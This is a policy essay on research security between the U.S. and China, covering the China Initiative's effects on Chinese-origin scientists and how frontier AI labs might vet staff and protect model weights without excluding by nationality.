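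In August 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their ties to foreign institutions within two weeks and end any problematic ones, or face losing funding (Hollingsworth 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). An official said Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among them. The audit relied on a list of 130 foreign institutions, mostly Chinese, which the Pentagon had updated in July.

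Sarah Spreitzer of ACE resented the suggestion that universities were bad partners. She said ACE had helped develop the first version of the list during Trump's first term, and that most of its members had moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions in the following years. If she is right, many universities acted before Congress attached a funding ban to the list.

In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 audited universities had complied, taking more than 80 "termination-related actions" between them. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) lists seven that the Pentagon praised for going beyond the minimum, including Penn State and the University of Southern California. Peck (2026) stressed in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the universities had risked losing their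 federal funding.

The result partly undercuts Spreitzer's account, since universities that had already left such partnerships would have had little to terminate. But the total averages fewer than three actions per university, and some were precautionary breaks with institutions that weren't on the list. Moolenaar praised the Pentagon for ending dozens of "dangerous collaborations with Chinese entities" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). The Pentagon's total doesn't show how many of the collaborations were dangerous, or whether any involved stolen research.

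Universities may have acted late because they discounted the risk until it threatened their budgets. Or they may have relied on the government to tell them which foreign institutions were dangerous, and acted when it did. This innocent explanation is less convincing for Harvard and Illinois, which could have looked into their own partners without waiting for the government.

### Does academic AI research hold secrets worth stealing?

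Most of the espionage that worries frontier labs has no close equivalent at universities. Universities rarely have enough computing power to train the most capable models. AI professors normally publish their best ideas, so a Chinese company can read them without recruiting anyone.

American universities now learn from Chinese AI research too. In The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, students describe a popular Stanford course whose final projects could use only Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2021, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one at ICLR, a leading AI conference, but by 2025 the numbers were nearly equal. A researcher at a frontier lab told the students that many of the exciting papers on training models with human feedback were coming from China. If he is right, cutting off joint work would deprive American researchers of some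 of the ideas they use.

University laboratories still have things a rival could use, including unpublished results, as the Duke case shows, and the practical know-how that papers leave out. Some professors also run companies. Chelsea Finn, who taught the Stanford course, raised $400 million for her robotics start-up, according to the students. A company's secrets don't count as fundamental research just because its founder also teaches, so a university has to know which work is part of the public project and which belongs to the company.

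For a foreign intelligence service interested in frontier AI, however, the most valuable target at a university may be a future lab employee. Labs recruit from universities, and a student who has nothing secret to share today may have access to model weights in three years. An intelligence officer could befriend her early, or learn which of her relatives could be threatened, and wait until she gets the job. No public case shows that this has happened at a frontier lab, but the officer who cultivated a GE Aviation engineer began with an invitation to speak at a university.

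Checking what a laboratory publishes would not reduce that risk. It would help more if students reported being approached, as Anna did, and if Chinese students could ask for help without fearing that the university would treat them as suspects. The students who wrote about China's AI research also want to change the visa rules, which require Chinese doctoral students to arrive intending to go home. They argue that every AI researcher who leaves will help build the next DeepSeek.

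## What did earlier investigations of Chinese-born scientists cost?

Opponents of restrictions on Chinese-born researchers usually predict that suspicion will drive those researchers to China. Federal officials investigated scientists with Chinese ties on a large scale between 2018 and 2022, which provides a way to check this prediction. Later studies found clear damage to these scientists' work, but the evidence that many left the country because of the investigations is weaker.

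### What the China Initiative pursued

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, trade-secret theft and other threats from the Chinese government. The department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2020) justified the focus on China by noting that about 80% of federal economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of trade-secret cases had some connection to China. These percentages are based on who was charged, so they partly reflect where investigators looked. The USC U.S.-China Institute quotes then-FBI director Christopher Wray as saying in 2020 that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours. That is almost 900 a year, though opening a case doesn't establish a crime.

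Some prosecutions in those years concerned stolen secrets, including that of Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who cultivated a GE Aviation engineer. In many of the cases against academics, prosecutors instead accused professors of failing to tell American funding agencies about a Chinese grant, salary or post. Whether a professor disclosed such ties doesn't show whether they stole or passed on secrets. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, counted about 150 academic scientists whom the government had openly investigated and two dozen whom it had charged with crimes.

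Several of these cases failed. In September 2021 a federal judge threw out charges that a University of Tennessee professor had lied about his Chinese ties when he applied for NASA grants, according to Courthouse News. The following January, prosecutors agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, a former University of Arkansas engineering professor, and he agreed to plead guilty to making one false statement to the FBI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022).

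Prosecutors did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who isn't of Chinese origin. He had failed to report cash from his work in China as income and had misled the FBI about it. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), who edits the *Science* journals, called this the programme's only significant conviction and pointed out that even here nobody had shown that scientific secrets went to China. His verdict is reasonable for the university cases, but he overlooks industrial ones such as Xu's.

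### The case against Gang Chen

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding ties to the Chinese government, and said he and his research group had received $29 million in foreign money while receiving $19 million in American grants. His lawyers replied that the prosecutors had made basic mistakes. One contract he was accused of hiding was between a Chinese university and an entire MIT department, according to Universal Hub's *MIT professor gets his life back*.

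Chen's laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year after his arrest, prosecutors dropped every charge. In her *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* (2022), the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts explained that her office had obtained new information about "materiality", meaning whether the alleged omissions could have affected the decision to award him a grant. This information emerged after further interviews with government officials. Rollins presented the dismissal as proof that prosecutors keep testing their evidence, but before arresting Chen they could have asked how the funding agency judged such omissions.

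The case against Chen was dismissed before a jury heard it, so Thorp was wrong to write that he had been acquitted. The dismissal leaves open whether his forms were complete, but it shows that the government could not prove he had committed a crime. By then, the government had already disrupted his research. Chen later moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics, according to *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

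### Why the department dropped the name

Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the programme in a speech on 23 February 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said he believed that real security concerns had driven the department's actions, and that the Chinese government's threat was distinct from that of other countries. But he also said that grouping cases under China's name had helped create the impression that prosecutors used a lower standard for people with Chinese ties. He thought the resulting loss of trust was itself a security problem, because it alienated the communities Beijing was targeting.

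Olsen replaced the programme with a strategy covering several hostile countries. His division would supervise university cases closely and ask whether each one affected national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure would be less likely to face charges. A year later, the law firm Dechert found in *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death" May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that prosecutors were still pursuing suspected Chinese espionage and theft but had abandoned some of the more technical cases.

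Defenders of tough enforcement can point out that the threat outlasted the programme. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration, and urges Washington to disrupt it. ITIF also wants more visas for AI researchers, so it evidently sees no contradiction between pursuing spies and recruiting abroad. Defenders could add that conviction counts understate the benefits. Court records would not show a professor who turned down a secret Chinese salary for fear of prosecution, and nobody has measured how many professors did so.

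### What frightened scientists told researchers

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at American universities for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to the Chen case. The charges against Chen were dismissed and Olsen gave his speech during the survey.

Of those who answered the survey, 42% were afraid to conduct research, 65% worried about working with colleagues in China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. The survey's most quoted figure, that 72% didn't feel safe as researchers, combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure. Among those who had held a federal grant, 45% wanted to avoid applying for another.

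These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin academics as a whole. The forum circulated the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations, and the response rate is unknown. People with a grievance had more reason to respond. Respondents were also older than Chinese-born academics in census data and about twice as likely to work in engineering or computing. Xie and colleagues warn that respondents may have tailored their answers to the survey's purpose, which would also exaggerate the harm.

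They argue that two other surveys found much the same thing, which is true of fear but less so of thoughts of leaving. In a University of Michigan survey of 295 academics at five universities (response rate 32%), 59% felt unsafe and 32% had thought about moving to Asia, compared with about 46% in the forum's survey.

Two-thirds of those who felt unsafe or unsure blamed federal investigations, but nearly as many blamed anti-Asian violence, which had become a greater concern during the pandemic. Attributing the whole 61% to the China Initiative therefore overstates its effect.

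Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. That fear is a plausible response to the Chen case, and giving up grants is much easier than moving a family to China.

### Did more of them actually go?

Xie and colleagues also tried to count departures, using the institutions listed on more than 2.3 million papers. They selected scientists who had one of 832 common Chinese surnames and whose first paper came from an American institution. They counted a scientist as leaving when he or she switched from listing an American institution to listing a Chinese one.

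Departures rose from 370 in 2010 to 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The researchers wrote that departures rose faster after the China Initiative began, but that depends on whether growth is measured in number of people or as a percentage. The table compares the actual 2021 totals with two projections from the 2010–2018 trend. One adds the same number of people each year, and the other applies the same percentage growth.

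| Field | 2018 | 2021, actual | 2021, same yearly increase | 2021, same percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 1,062 | 1,490 | 1,322 | 1,577 |
| Engineering and computer science | 196 | 298 | 241 | 278 |

Across all fields, departures in 2021 were 168 above one projection of the trend and 87 below the other. In engineering and computer science, they exceeded both projections, by 57 and 20. This is some evidence of an effect in the fields closest to AI, but the effect is small for a country with thousands of Chinese-origin researchers in those fields.

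Fear may not explain even all of this excess. The number of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States was also growing, so more would have left each year even if each person's chance of leaving had stayed the same. Many scientists once held posts in both countries, but such arrangements became much rarer in this period. A professor who already lived in Beijing and gave up his American post would count as a departure. The pandemic also distorted the timing, with total departures rising by only 42 in 2020 and then by 275 in 2021, probably in part because people had postponed their moves.

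### What the medical investigations did to research

The best evidence of harm comes from medicine. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known investigations involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90% concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

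In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) looked for effects on a much larger group, 35,140 senior life scientists at American institutions who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. They compared the change in this group's output after 2018 with the change for 78,086 who had published with people in other foreign countries but not China. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the closure of American laboratories in 2020, would cancel out.

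After adjusting for differences between the groups it compared, one study found that scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer medical papers than they otherwise would have. For a scientist with the group's average output, that is about one fewer paper every eight years. Citations to their medical papers fell by 10.1%. The drop could mean that the work was worse, other scientists had become less willing to cite it, or both.

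The losses extended well beyond the people under investigation, to scientists at every career stage and at most institutions, including those with no publicly known case. Asian and non-Asian scientists lost citations at similar rates overall, but Asian scientists lost more on NIH-funded or Chinese-funded work.

The effects of the investigations are hard to separate from those of the pandemic, because China closed its borders for longer than most countries and its laboratories may have been unusually hard to work with. Jia and colleagues point out that the decline started in 2019, but papers published that year kept collecting citations during the pandemic, so the date doesn't rule out the pandemic as a cause. Their comparison of fields is better evidence. Citations fell further in fields that depended more on NIH money, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible. Citations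 also fell further in fields with more US–China collaboration, but China's lockdowns could explain that too.

The researchers interviewed 12 scientists to find out why output had fallen. The NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, and one had nearly closed his or her laboratory. Others who had not been investigated felt they had to choose between federal grants and Chinese partners, because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Giving up the partners meant losing equipment, collaborators and a way to recruit graduate students. Scientists of Chinese heritage felt this pressure more strongly, and the few who thought their research had hardly suffered had no Chinese heritage. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each experience was, but they explain how 214 investigations could affect thousands of people.

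Jia and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese co-authors became somewhat more likely than the comparison group to move abroad after 2018. So few moved that leaving them out didn't change the results.

### Lost grants and new topics

Li and colleagues extended the comparison to science and engineering, including computing. They matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with co-authors in China to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were in other countries. From 2019 onward, the first group received 17.5% less federal research money per year than the second.

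The data can't show how much of the gap came from scientists no longer applying and how much from reviewers turning them down. Many scientists changed topics, and those who did lost less funding on average. But changing topics did little or nothing to protect early-career scientists, those of Asian descent, or those in the most politically sensitive fields.

By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Dropouts were most common in fields such as engineering, computing and physical science. Li and colleagues counted someone as having dropped out after three years without a paper, so a scientist who moved to a Chinese university would normally not be counted, because she would keep publishing. A scientist who joined an American frontier lab and stopped publishing would count as a dropout, although her work might be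 more valuable than before.

A Chinese government foundation funded this study, though Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern using different scientists and a different measure. But matching people on their earlier careers doesn't remove the effect of China's long border closure.

### Better prospects in China

Scientists may also return because life in China has improved. Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026), in *Catch-Up and Come Home*, estimated how strongly rising incomes attract people back. They tracked more than 270,000 software developers who had moved between countries, using the locations the developers listed on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They compared developers who had taken the same route in different years, so that permanent differences between countries, such as language and distance, would not affect the result.

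Their forecast uses a simple formula:

Proportional change in the yearly return rate = exp(0.315 × G) − 1

G is how much the income gap between home and abroad narrows, measured in logarithms. For China, G is expected to be 0.21 by 2035. By the formula, that would raise the share of Chinese developers who return each year by 6.8%, from about 1.8% to 1.9%.

On these figures, rising average incomes alone would not explain a 40% increase in departures over three years, but investigations did not necessarily cause the rest. Varga and colleagues measure income per person across the whole economy, which is a poor guide to the attraction of a new laboratory in Shenzhen or a large salary at a Chinese AI company. They also don't test the effect of enforcement. None of these studies compared Chinese-origin scientists who had similar offers from China but faced different levels of scrutiny in America,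 which would be necessary to separate the effect of the offers from that of the scrutiny.

### How fear and high retention can both be real

Most of the academics surveyed had thought about leaving, yet 87 of the 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced were still at American institutions six years later. These findings are compatible, partly because thinking about leaving is easier than moving, which means finding a job, uprooting a family and perhaps giving up a research group. Xie and colleagues also write that the vast majority prefer to stay.

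AI researchers also had an alternative to grant-funded work that many other scientists lacked. The NIH investigations and many of the university prosecutions began with federal grant paperwork, which an engineer at Google or Meta doesn't have to fill in. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies. An AI professor afraid of federal grants could find a well-paid job in industry without leaving California, while a cancer researcher would have had fewer such choices.

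A sample of 100 is also too small to reveal a modest effect. If the investigations pushed three of the ten researchers who moved to China into going, the retention rate would otherwise have been 90%, a difference well within the margin of error. Sheehan and Zhuang also had no comparison group to show how many would have left in years without the investigations.

Xie and colleagues cite another figure of 87%, which is easy to confuse with this one. It is the share of new Chinese doctoral graduates from 2005 to 2015 who intended to stay in the United States, so it can't show how anyone reacted to a programme that began in 2018.

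Six years is also only part of a career. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed doctoral graduates over four decades and found that America keeps much of the benefit of their research even after they emigrate. The American share of patent citations to their research falls from 70% to 50% when they leave, but remains five times the share of the country they move to. Losing a scientist who publishes is therefore less serious than it first appears. The finding is less reassuring for a frontier lab, because an engineer's unpublished knowledge may be useful mainly to her next employer.

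American universities also kept hiring computer science professors of Chinese descent. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 of them and found that about half had started their jobs after 2018. But the study covers only professors who were in their posts at the time, so it can't show how many older colleagues had left.

The studies give good reason to expect that broad suspicion would make Chinese-origin researchers less productive and more cautious, but weaker reason to expect that they would leave in large numbers. An AI lab should also be careful about applying these findings to its own staff, because its situation may differ in two ways. A routine background check is much less frightening than an FBI investigation, but a rule like the June 2026 export order can stop people from doing their jobs even if nobody suspects them.

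### Qian Xuesen

Supporters of open recruitment often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who came to the United States in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The following year the government accused him of having been a Communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. It detained him and restricted his movements for five years, then deported him in 1955 to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

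Qian's case shows that one departure can do enormous damage and that a government can cause the loss it fears, but not how often this happens. China had other scientists and received missiles and designs from the Soviet Union, so it would probably have built its own missiles without Qian, though perhaps later. The US government eventually deported Qian, whereas a modern AI researcher might respond to a hostile atmosphere by choosing a better job abroad.

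A more recent example is the AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he returned to China to run an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues report that a widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump for sending him home. The thanks were a joke by a pseudonymous writer, so they are poor evidence of why Zhu left. A yearly count of departures would give him the same weight as a graduate student whose visa had run out.

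## Can a lab screen its staff closely without excluding by nationality?

A lab can screen staff closely for most jobs without excluding anyone by nationality. It can match the depth of each check to the damage a person's access would allow, as defence contractors have done for decades. Nationality still matters because export law treats Chinese nationals more strictly than most people for some of the work, and because a lab can verify much less about a person's past in China than in California.

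### Grading the post before the person

Companies that handle export-controlled technology write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for commitment from managers, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel argue that every frontier lab should have such a plan if its foreign staff might reach controlled material.

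Khawam and Schnabel would change one part of the usual plan by having labs log what staff ask an internal model and what it answers. An aircraft maker can log who opened a stored drawing, but a lab's internal model can produce controlled information on request, including information nobody saved in a file.

They would have labs vet most employees only by confirming immigration status and checking names against government lists of restricted people. Staff who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also face a review of their "substantive contacts". The term comes from the arms-export rules and covers regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests someone might pass technology on.

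The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and checks that continue after hiring. Federal agencies already grade their national security posts by the damage the holder could do, under the regulation *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* (eCFR).

### One applicant, three posts

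Suppose a Chinese national on a work visa applies to a lab. She earned her doctorate in the United States. Her parents live in Hangzhou, and she calls them every week and visits once a year.

| Post | What she could reach | Vetting | Export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing software | No unreleased models | Immigration status and restricted lists | Probably none |
| Testing whether an unreleased model can help with hacking or weapons | The model and its answers | Also travel, contacts and finances | Perhaps for some answers; policy of denial for arms data |
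| Moving weights between data centres | Raw weights | Also a clearance-style questionnaire and continuing checks | If the government controls the model, as it briefly did with two of Anthropic's |

She should get the billing job as easily as anyone else. For the testing job, the reviewer will find that she regularly travels to China and keeps in contact with Chinese citizens, as almost anyone with parents there would. A reviewer who stopped there would in effect be screening by nationality. The reviewer also needs to ask whether her relatives work for the state, whether anyone has approached her on her visits, and whether she has money or business in China.

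If the answers are reassuring, the lab can hire her as a tester but keep her off work meant to draw weapons information out of the model. A lab can't always tell in advance whether the model's output will count as arms data, and the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

For the third job, the lab might decide that Chinese officers could too easily reach her parents, and turn her down. It should then also turn down a US citizen whose parents live in Hangzhou. A Chinese national who moved to California as a child and has nobody left in China should have a better chance than either.

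### Controls that apply to everyone

A lab can also make theft harder for anyone who attempts it. It can give fewer people access to the weights, require two people to approve any copying, and record file transfers. It can also divide research so that each engineer knows only their own part of a training method.

In the hypothetical lab described earlier, 100 people had access to the weights, and removing the 20 Chinese nationals among them cut expected thefts by 56%. Suppose the lab instead keeps all 100 but requires a second person to approve any access. If a thief could recruit or fool one colleague in ten, expected thefts would fall by 90%. The two-person rule would prevent more thefts than the exclusion unless more than 44% of colleagues could be recruited or fooled.

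That calculation holds only if nobody can get around the approval system and the second person pays attention. Someone who approves 50 requests a day may stop reading them. At Google, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge while Ding was in China, apparently as a favour.

Logs help only if the lab keeps them long enough. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends keeping camera footage and entry records for computing facilities for 90 days. Ding uploaded his first 1,000 files more than seven months before Google went back and found them. If Google had kept its file-transfer records for only 90 days, it would have had none for those uploads.

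### RAND's levels and the SL5 standard

RAND's study of model weights defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds organised criminal gangs and some insiders, and Level 4 adds the routine operations of the most capable states. Level 5, or SL5, should withstand the operations those states care about most.

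Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted detailed requirements for SL5, the top level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs and wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to $1 billion. Their requirements would keep the weights in isolated "enclaves" and physically limit how much data can leave, so that a thief who got past every other control would still struggle to get a whole model out.

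Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels. At the third, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they would also have to give notice of travel, and the lab would interview them and their referees. Only people at the fifth could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they could not enter alone. The lab would recheck everyone, from every 18 months at the lowest level to every 13 months at the highest.

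These rules target some of the conduct that Google missed in Ding's case, but Ding lied about his second job, so a lab would need to check what staff say about outside work.

The draft asks more of ordinary staff than Khawam and Schnabel do. Even its lowest level requires a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form the government uses for security clearances. Requiring the form from everyone avoids singling out foreigners and saves time when someone changes teams. But it also makes a billing engineer disclose a great deal for little benefit, so the lighter check seems better for jobs that have little to do with the models.

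Thiergart and colleagues don't exclude any nationality, but they haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also doubt that private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, but they may not endorse all of it, and their companies may not have adopted it.

### Why labs can't simply use security clearances

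According to Gekker and colleagues, standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. A government investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and a false answer can carry legal penalties.

A lab can't order such an investigation for anyone it chooses. RAND explains that the applicant needs a federal agency as sponsor and official duties that require access to classified information. A full clearance also normally requires US citizenship. A plan that gave the best jobs only to people with clearances would therefore exclude Chinese nationals, including those with green cards, even if it never mentioned China.

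Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government instead run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. These checks could cover people of any citizenship.

Clearance-style vetting is unpleasant for everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that people may have to discuss their sexual preferences and drug habits, and get permission before attending a conference abroad. Such vetting may drive researchers to rival labs, so a lab should limit it to a few posts.

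### What the law allows

California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, regulates background reports through its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. An employer that buys such a report must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let her ask for a copy.

Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that the state law in effect prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. He wants Congress to override the law for technology companies. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies and universities defend against economic espionage.

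The law doesn't forbid the check. Letting applicants read the resulting report would show a spy what investigators knew, but it would also let an honest applicant correct a mistake. For instance, an investigator could confuse the two researchers called Yao Shunyu and record that the one who joined Google had worked for Tencent.

Khawam and Schnabel propose a narrower override, limited to the law's procedures and defined sensitive roles. They also suggest that the government could keep the secret material and send the lab only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources but leave the applicant unable to challenge an error, so she would need an independent way to appeal.

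Federal law limits how a lab can use nationality in screening. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, asylees and many green-card holders. That protection doesn't cover people on work visas. Green-card holders lose it if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, so some Chinese nationals who have lived in America for decades no longer have it.

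If a lab closed a job to Chinese visa-holders but not to Indian or British ones, it would risk a national-origin claim. The claim might fail, because the Supreme Court held in 1973 that a citizenship requirement isn't in itself national-origin discrimination.

Both laws make exceptions for security, but a lab can't create one for itself. Under Title VII, an employer may reject someone who fails a security requirement that a statute or presidential order imposes on the job. The immigration law lets an employer require citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract calls for it. A lab that wanted only citizens to handle its weights would face much less legal risk if the federal government required it.

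The Justice Department has also acted against employers it accused of misusing export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from green-card holders during export checks. The department sued SpaceX that year, alleging the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying by wrongly claiming that export law barred it from hiring them. Export law treats both groups like citizens. The department dropped the SpaceX case in 2025, so no court ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

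### Licences for Chinese nationals

Someone who passes the vetting may still need a deemed-export licence. The employer must send the person's résumé with each application, and officials use it to judge whether the technology might reach people who aren't authorised to have it. They can make approval conditional on safeguards in the lab's control plan. According to Just Security, exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

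A good control plan limits this burden to a few jobs, but it can't protect a lab from sudden rule changes, because the Commerce Department can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by letter. *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, says that in June the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. A lab that already recorded each employee's access and export status could at least keep its American staff working while it applied for licences for the others.

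### What graded vetting can't do

Vetting examines a person's past, but Chinese intelligence may threaten them after they pass. Under the draft SL5 standard, someone threatened a month after a check might not be checked again for a year, unless monitoring picked up a warning sign. Delaney and colleagues accept that even excellent personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents. They want labs to tell regulators whether they train staff to recognise coercion and whether staff can report it confidentially.

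Lyons would go further and offer Chinese researchers protection instead of prosecution if they report pressure and cooperate. This might persuade some to come forward, but the United States can't protect their parents in China. A lab should therefore assume that some threatened employees will stay silent, and rely on two-person approval to limit what any of them can take.

Records in China are also hard to check. An American investigator can confirm a Stanford degree with a phone call, but usually can't find out whether an applicant's uncle works for the Ministry of State Security. Lyons says a company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. He proposes a public register in which organisations operating in America would disclose foreign state support, including any key employees in talent programmes. The register would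 rely on organisations to report honestly, which a spy's sponsor would have every reason not to do.

A lab then has to decide what to do about answers it can't verify. If it treats every gap in the record as a failure, it will reject nearly everyone who grew up in China, and its vetting will work like a nationality ban. If it ignores the gaps, it will learn little about the people Chinese intelligence finds easiest to reach. A sensible compromise is to give employees with such gaps narrower access at first and widen it as they build a record in America that the lab can check. But a Chinese-born engineer may then wait years for work that an equally able American gets immediately.

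Contact-based reviews would still fall mostly on Chinese-born staff, who are the most likely to have family in China. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies (ODNI), forbids government vetting staff to discriminate unlawfully. But a reviewer can follow every rule and still treat a weekly call to a mother in Hangzhou as more suspicious than one to a mother in Riyadh. Labs could test for this by giving reviewers files that differ only in the country and comparing their decisions.

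Technical controls also protect weights much better than know-how. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and an enclave lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 231 days. A 100-kilobyte description of how to train the model would take one second, and an engineer who remembered the method wouldn't need a connection. Dividing research into compartments limits what each person can remember, but it also stops researchers from learning from one another. It makes sense for a few methods that would give a rival a large advantage, but applying it to all of a lab's research would do more harm than good.

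NSPM-11 offered government help with vetting in June 2026, but a lab that depends on federal contracts will find it hard to ignore a recommendation against hiring someone, even when officials give no reasons. An administration in a dispute with that lab could then slow its hiring without issuing an order. Deadlines, written reasons where secrecy allows, and an independent appeal would reduce this risk.

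### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Senator Tom Cotton said at a February 2025 hearing that about 8,000 of the labs' 40,000 foreign visitors in a recent year came from China or Russia (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). The figure doesn't show how many could access sensitive work or stole anything.

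Counterintelligence officers at each laboratory screen staff and visitors, and the department uses a "risk matrix" to decide which technologies need tighter controls. Three laboratories run by the department's nuclear security agency already had a ban on citizens of adversary countries. The other laboratories could admit them after a review.

Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories during Donald Trump's first term, told the committee that the system gave individual laboratories too much discretion. He had heard that a Chinese employee could recommend a Chinese group for a visit and perhaps even approve it. He wanted under secretaries to make every such decision themselves, and supported a default ban on citizens of adversary countries, with waivers. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved such a ban 17 to 0, but it didn't become law that year.

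A default ban with waivers could admit the same people as default access with reviews. In practice, the result depends on how many cases officials can handle. One official responsible for 8,000 visitors a year would have to decide 32 cases every working day. That official would either approve them with little thought or let applications pile up, which would amount to a ban.

Dabbar also described a rule that applied to researchers of any nationality, including Americans paid by China. When he took office, he said, laboratory researchers could legally work for China at the same time, so his team banned them from joining China's talent programmes.

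A frontier lab could copy the risk matrix and the ban on second salaries. The screening would be harder to copy, because the department's counterintelligence staff belong to the intelligence community and a company's don't. Excluding people also has different consequences for a frontier lab, which may lose an engineer who would have helped build its next model, while a national laboratory that turns away a visitor loses a collaboration.

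### Who supports which approach

Cotton and the committee's chairman, Mike Lee, favour the default ban for national laboratories. They argue that Chinese law can compel citizens to hand over what they know, and Cotton adds that China doesn't admit American scientists to equivalent sites. The argument about compulsion applies equally to frontier labs, but the one about reciprocity is weaker there because a company hires an engineer for her work, not as a favour to China.

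Arnold wants federal clearances for staff who work on high-risk models, which he compares to nuclear facilities. He doesn't call for a ban on foreigners, but his proposal would exclude most of them if the usual citizenship requirement for clearances applied. Requiring clearances would be easier to defend for a small team guarding model weights than for everyone who trains a model.

Supporters of graded vetting include Khawam and Schnabel, who fear that exclusion would send researchers to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, asked the government to help companies that build and run advanced AI data centres screen their personnel (IFP, 2025). Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in its proposed national programme to protect AI. Lyons wants much tougher checks than labs use now, but he also calls America's ability to attract Chinese talent a decisive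 advantage. At the Senate hearing, Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, proposed a faster route for foreign researchers who accept clear rules. She warned that both ignoring the threat and shutting foreigners out would help China.

Some members of Congress have looked for a compromise. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee posted a proposed amendment that would have the government write voluntary guidance for AI contractors on vetting people according to the sensitivity of their access. Senator Banks has backed a requirement that AI companies with government contracts report possible insider threats, and he singled out Chinese nationals when he explained it, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. If the final rule defines a threat by conduct, it could improve security without excluding anyone, but if companies start reporting people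 because of their nationality, it will discourage Chinese staff from coming forward.

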